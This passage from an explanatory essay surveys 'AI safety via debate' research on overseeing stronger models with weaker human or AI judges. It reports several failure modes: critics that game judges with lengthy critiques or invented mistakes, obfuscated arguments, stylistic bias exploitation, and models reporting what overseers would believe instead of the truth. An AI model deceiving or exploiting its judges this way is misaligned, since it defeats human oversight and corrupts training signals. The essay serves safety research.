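2. Each gives its argument to a judge, who is a person or a weaker model.
3. Each sees the other's argument and replies, for a fixed number of rounds.
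4. The judge decides which side is right.
5. If the debate is part of training, the winner gets a reward at the loser's expense, so both machines learn to argue in whatever way wins.

The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Suppose one machine's answer depends on a calculation with 1,024 steps, far too many for the judge to check. The other machine requests the result at the halfway point and identifies which half contains the mistake. Each exchange halves the part in dispute, so after ten exchanges only one step is left, which the judge can check herself. As with interactive proofs, a weak judge can settle a claim that she couldn't have worked out on her own.

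This works only if the second machine can find the mistake. A dishonest machine might produce a long argument of plausible-looking steps, and its opponent could be sure the conclusion was false but unable to say where the argument failed. Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a form of debate meant to reduce the problem. One machine breaks its claim into parts and the second estimates how probable each part is, so the second machine doesn't have to identify the exact mistake. The same group showed in 2023 that, in suitably designed debates, an honest machine can win with a moderate amount of computation even if its opponent has vastly more. These results concern questions with exact answers and a judge who follows the rules, so experiments are needed to show how debate works with real judges.

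### What the judge can see

The most encouraging early results came from debates in which the judge lacked some of the evidence. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about a text that the judge wasn't allowed to read. The usual comparison is with *consultancy*, in which one model argues unopposed for one answer. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy, and more accurate still when the debaters were more persuasive.

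An earlier study led by Zachary Kenton, also published in 2024, used tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic, in which the judge could see everything the debaters could. Debate's lead over consultancy was smaller on these tasks, and debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. In Hall's terms, debate seems good for getting evidence out of a database expert, who can be forced to produce the relevant passage, but less good for conveying an analyst expert's conclusions.

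Consultancy can also be too easy to beat, because many experiments make the consultant argue for an assigned answer even when it is wrong. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, avoided this by letting a model choose its own answer, and in the debates a critic then said whether it agreed. They tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles, with a score that weights recognising right and wrong answers equally. Compared with consultancy, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points for three pairs and made no clear difference for the other two.

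Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the judge tended to summarise the objections rather than check them, and it checked much less than it had without a critic. The team admits that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the second condition matches Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help only as far as they let people verify the advice.

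Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong answers. In the three successful pairs, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 points. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so one good objection may help about as much as a full debate.

### Human judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on 507 people who weren't experts in the subjects debated. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate about them and chose again. The team arranged for about half the people to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

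Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy. So the debates moved people towards the truth on average, but not very far. A coin toss would score 50%, and in a group of this size (about 90 people, judging from the percentages) a score of 57.6% could be chance. The final scores for debate and consultancy aren't clearly different either, and the debate group had more room to improve because it began lower.

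The results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that may be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A developer who tested debate with people and then used a small model as the judge to save money could therefore make the judgments worse.

Style can also sway human judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories. One side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, the team rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known bias, for instance by adding jargon or length. This shifted verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whichever side was telling the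 truth.

The study had too few judges to show which of the four biases mattered. The figure may also be too high for debates in general, because the team kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six AI judges. In training, though, the reward would select for persuasive style in much the same way. If both sides learned the same tricks, their effects might partly cancel out, but the experiment didn't test this.

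### Debate as training

Kenton and colleagues tested how machines learn from debating by adding a critic to their experiment on approval. One copy of the model solved a mathematics problem, another argued that the solution was wrong, and the weaker model judged between them. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's eight votes that it won, and the critic's was the remaining share.

Here is the highest accuracy the solver reached on new problems under each kind of reward:

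| Reward | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge's approval | 72.6% |
| Judge's decision after a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answer | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between training on approval and training on the correct answers. Accuracy then stayed near its peak instead of falling, which matters more because a developer without the answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

The success depended on limiting the length of the critiques. Without a limit, they kept getting longer, and the critic won almost every time because the judge favoured length. The team thinks machines trained by debate will probably learn to exploit the judge by default. In a similar experiment at about the same time, Wells and colleagues found that accuracy rose but the critic exploited the judge. When Kenton and colleagues used a weaker judge, the critic often invented mistakes and the judge believed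 it. Letting the solver reply improved the judge's decisions, so rebuttals may help a weak judge more than Elasky's results suggest.

In another test, the team used the correct answers to train critics directly. A critic soon learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but one rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth made slow progress, perhaps because the judge was stubborn or inconsistent. So even a machine rewarded for sharing what it has worked out may fail to convince a weaker judge. All the tests used mathematics problems with definite answers, and the team doesn't know whether debate would help as much on questions without them.

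### Machines that make the same mistakes

A second machine can expose the first machine's mistake only if it doesn't make the same one. Suppose that each of two machines is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions:

| Share of the first machine's errors that the second also makes | Errors that the second machine disputes | Chance of error when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent errors) | 95% | 0.3% |
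| 30% | 70% | 1.6% |
| 60% | 40% | 3.1% |
| 100% | None | 5% |

If the two machines' errors are independent, they are very unlikely to be wrong when they agree. If the second machine shares 60% of the first one's errors, the chance that they are wrong when they agree is about eleven times as high as with independent errors. If they share every error, the second machine's agreement adds no evidence, just as a disciple adds nothing to his master's word.

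Real models make the same errors more often than they would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The rate was substantially higher for more accurate models, and for models from the same developer or with the same basic design. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used a different measure and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Similarity rose only slightly with question difficulty, so hard questions that mislead every model in the same way don't seem to be the main reason.

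The trend makes it harder to use machines as checks on each other, since the best critic available is likely to share many of the first machine's blind spots. In many debate experiments, both sides are copies of one model. A copy can still catch a slip, because checking a solution is often easier than finding it, which may explain why debate did well in mathematics. It is much less likely to correct a false belief that both copies learned from the same text. If the rules assign one copy to the true side anyway, it has to argue for a claim that its own calculations count against.

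Using different models as judges may help. Voudouris and colleagues argued in 2026 that dishonest debaters could win by exploiting a judge's systematic errors, and that a varied jury might reduce the risk. Carro and colleagues tested this with panels of seven AI judges who discussed a debate after reading it. Panels of different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% during the discussion, while panels of one model went from 50.9% to 48.1%, a small fall that could be due to chance. In the uniform panels, a minority gave in more often when it was right than when it was wrong, while the varied panels showed the opposite pattern. But the judges in varied panels also had different invented backgrounds, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from using different models.

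Human judges did best when they read the debates separately and then voted, with more weight given to confident votes. This raised the accuracy of the group's decision from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate afterwards made no difference.

Machines from different developers could still make the same mistake about the vault. If both learned from human approval, both may have learned to report what a person would believe after watching the footage. A debate rewards one of them for mentioning the swapped diamond, but only if it convinces the judge. If the only evidence is an effect in the transistors that no person understands, the machine that reports it may lose to the one that cites the footage. Christiano and colleagues concluded for related reasons that debate wouldn't solve their problem even if it worked as its designers hoped.

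A developer can estimate how many errors two machines share by testing both on questions with known answers. Elasky and colleagues suggest a similar test before anyone relies on a critic, to find out whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge checks what the critic says. The estimate of shared errors may be too low for questions that people can't answer, just as an error rate measured on checkable claims may be too low for claims that can't be checked.
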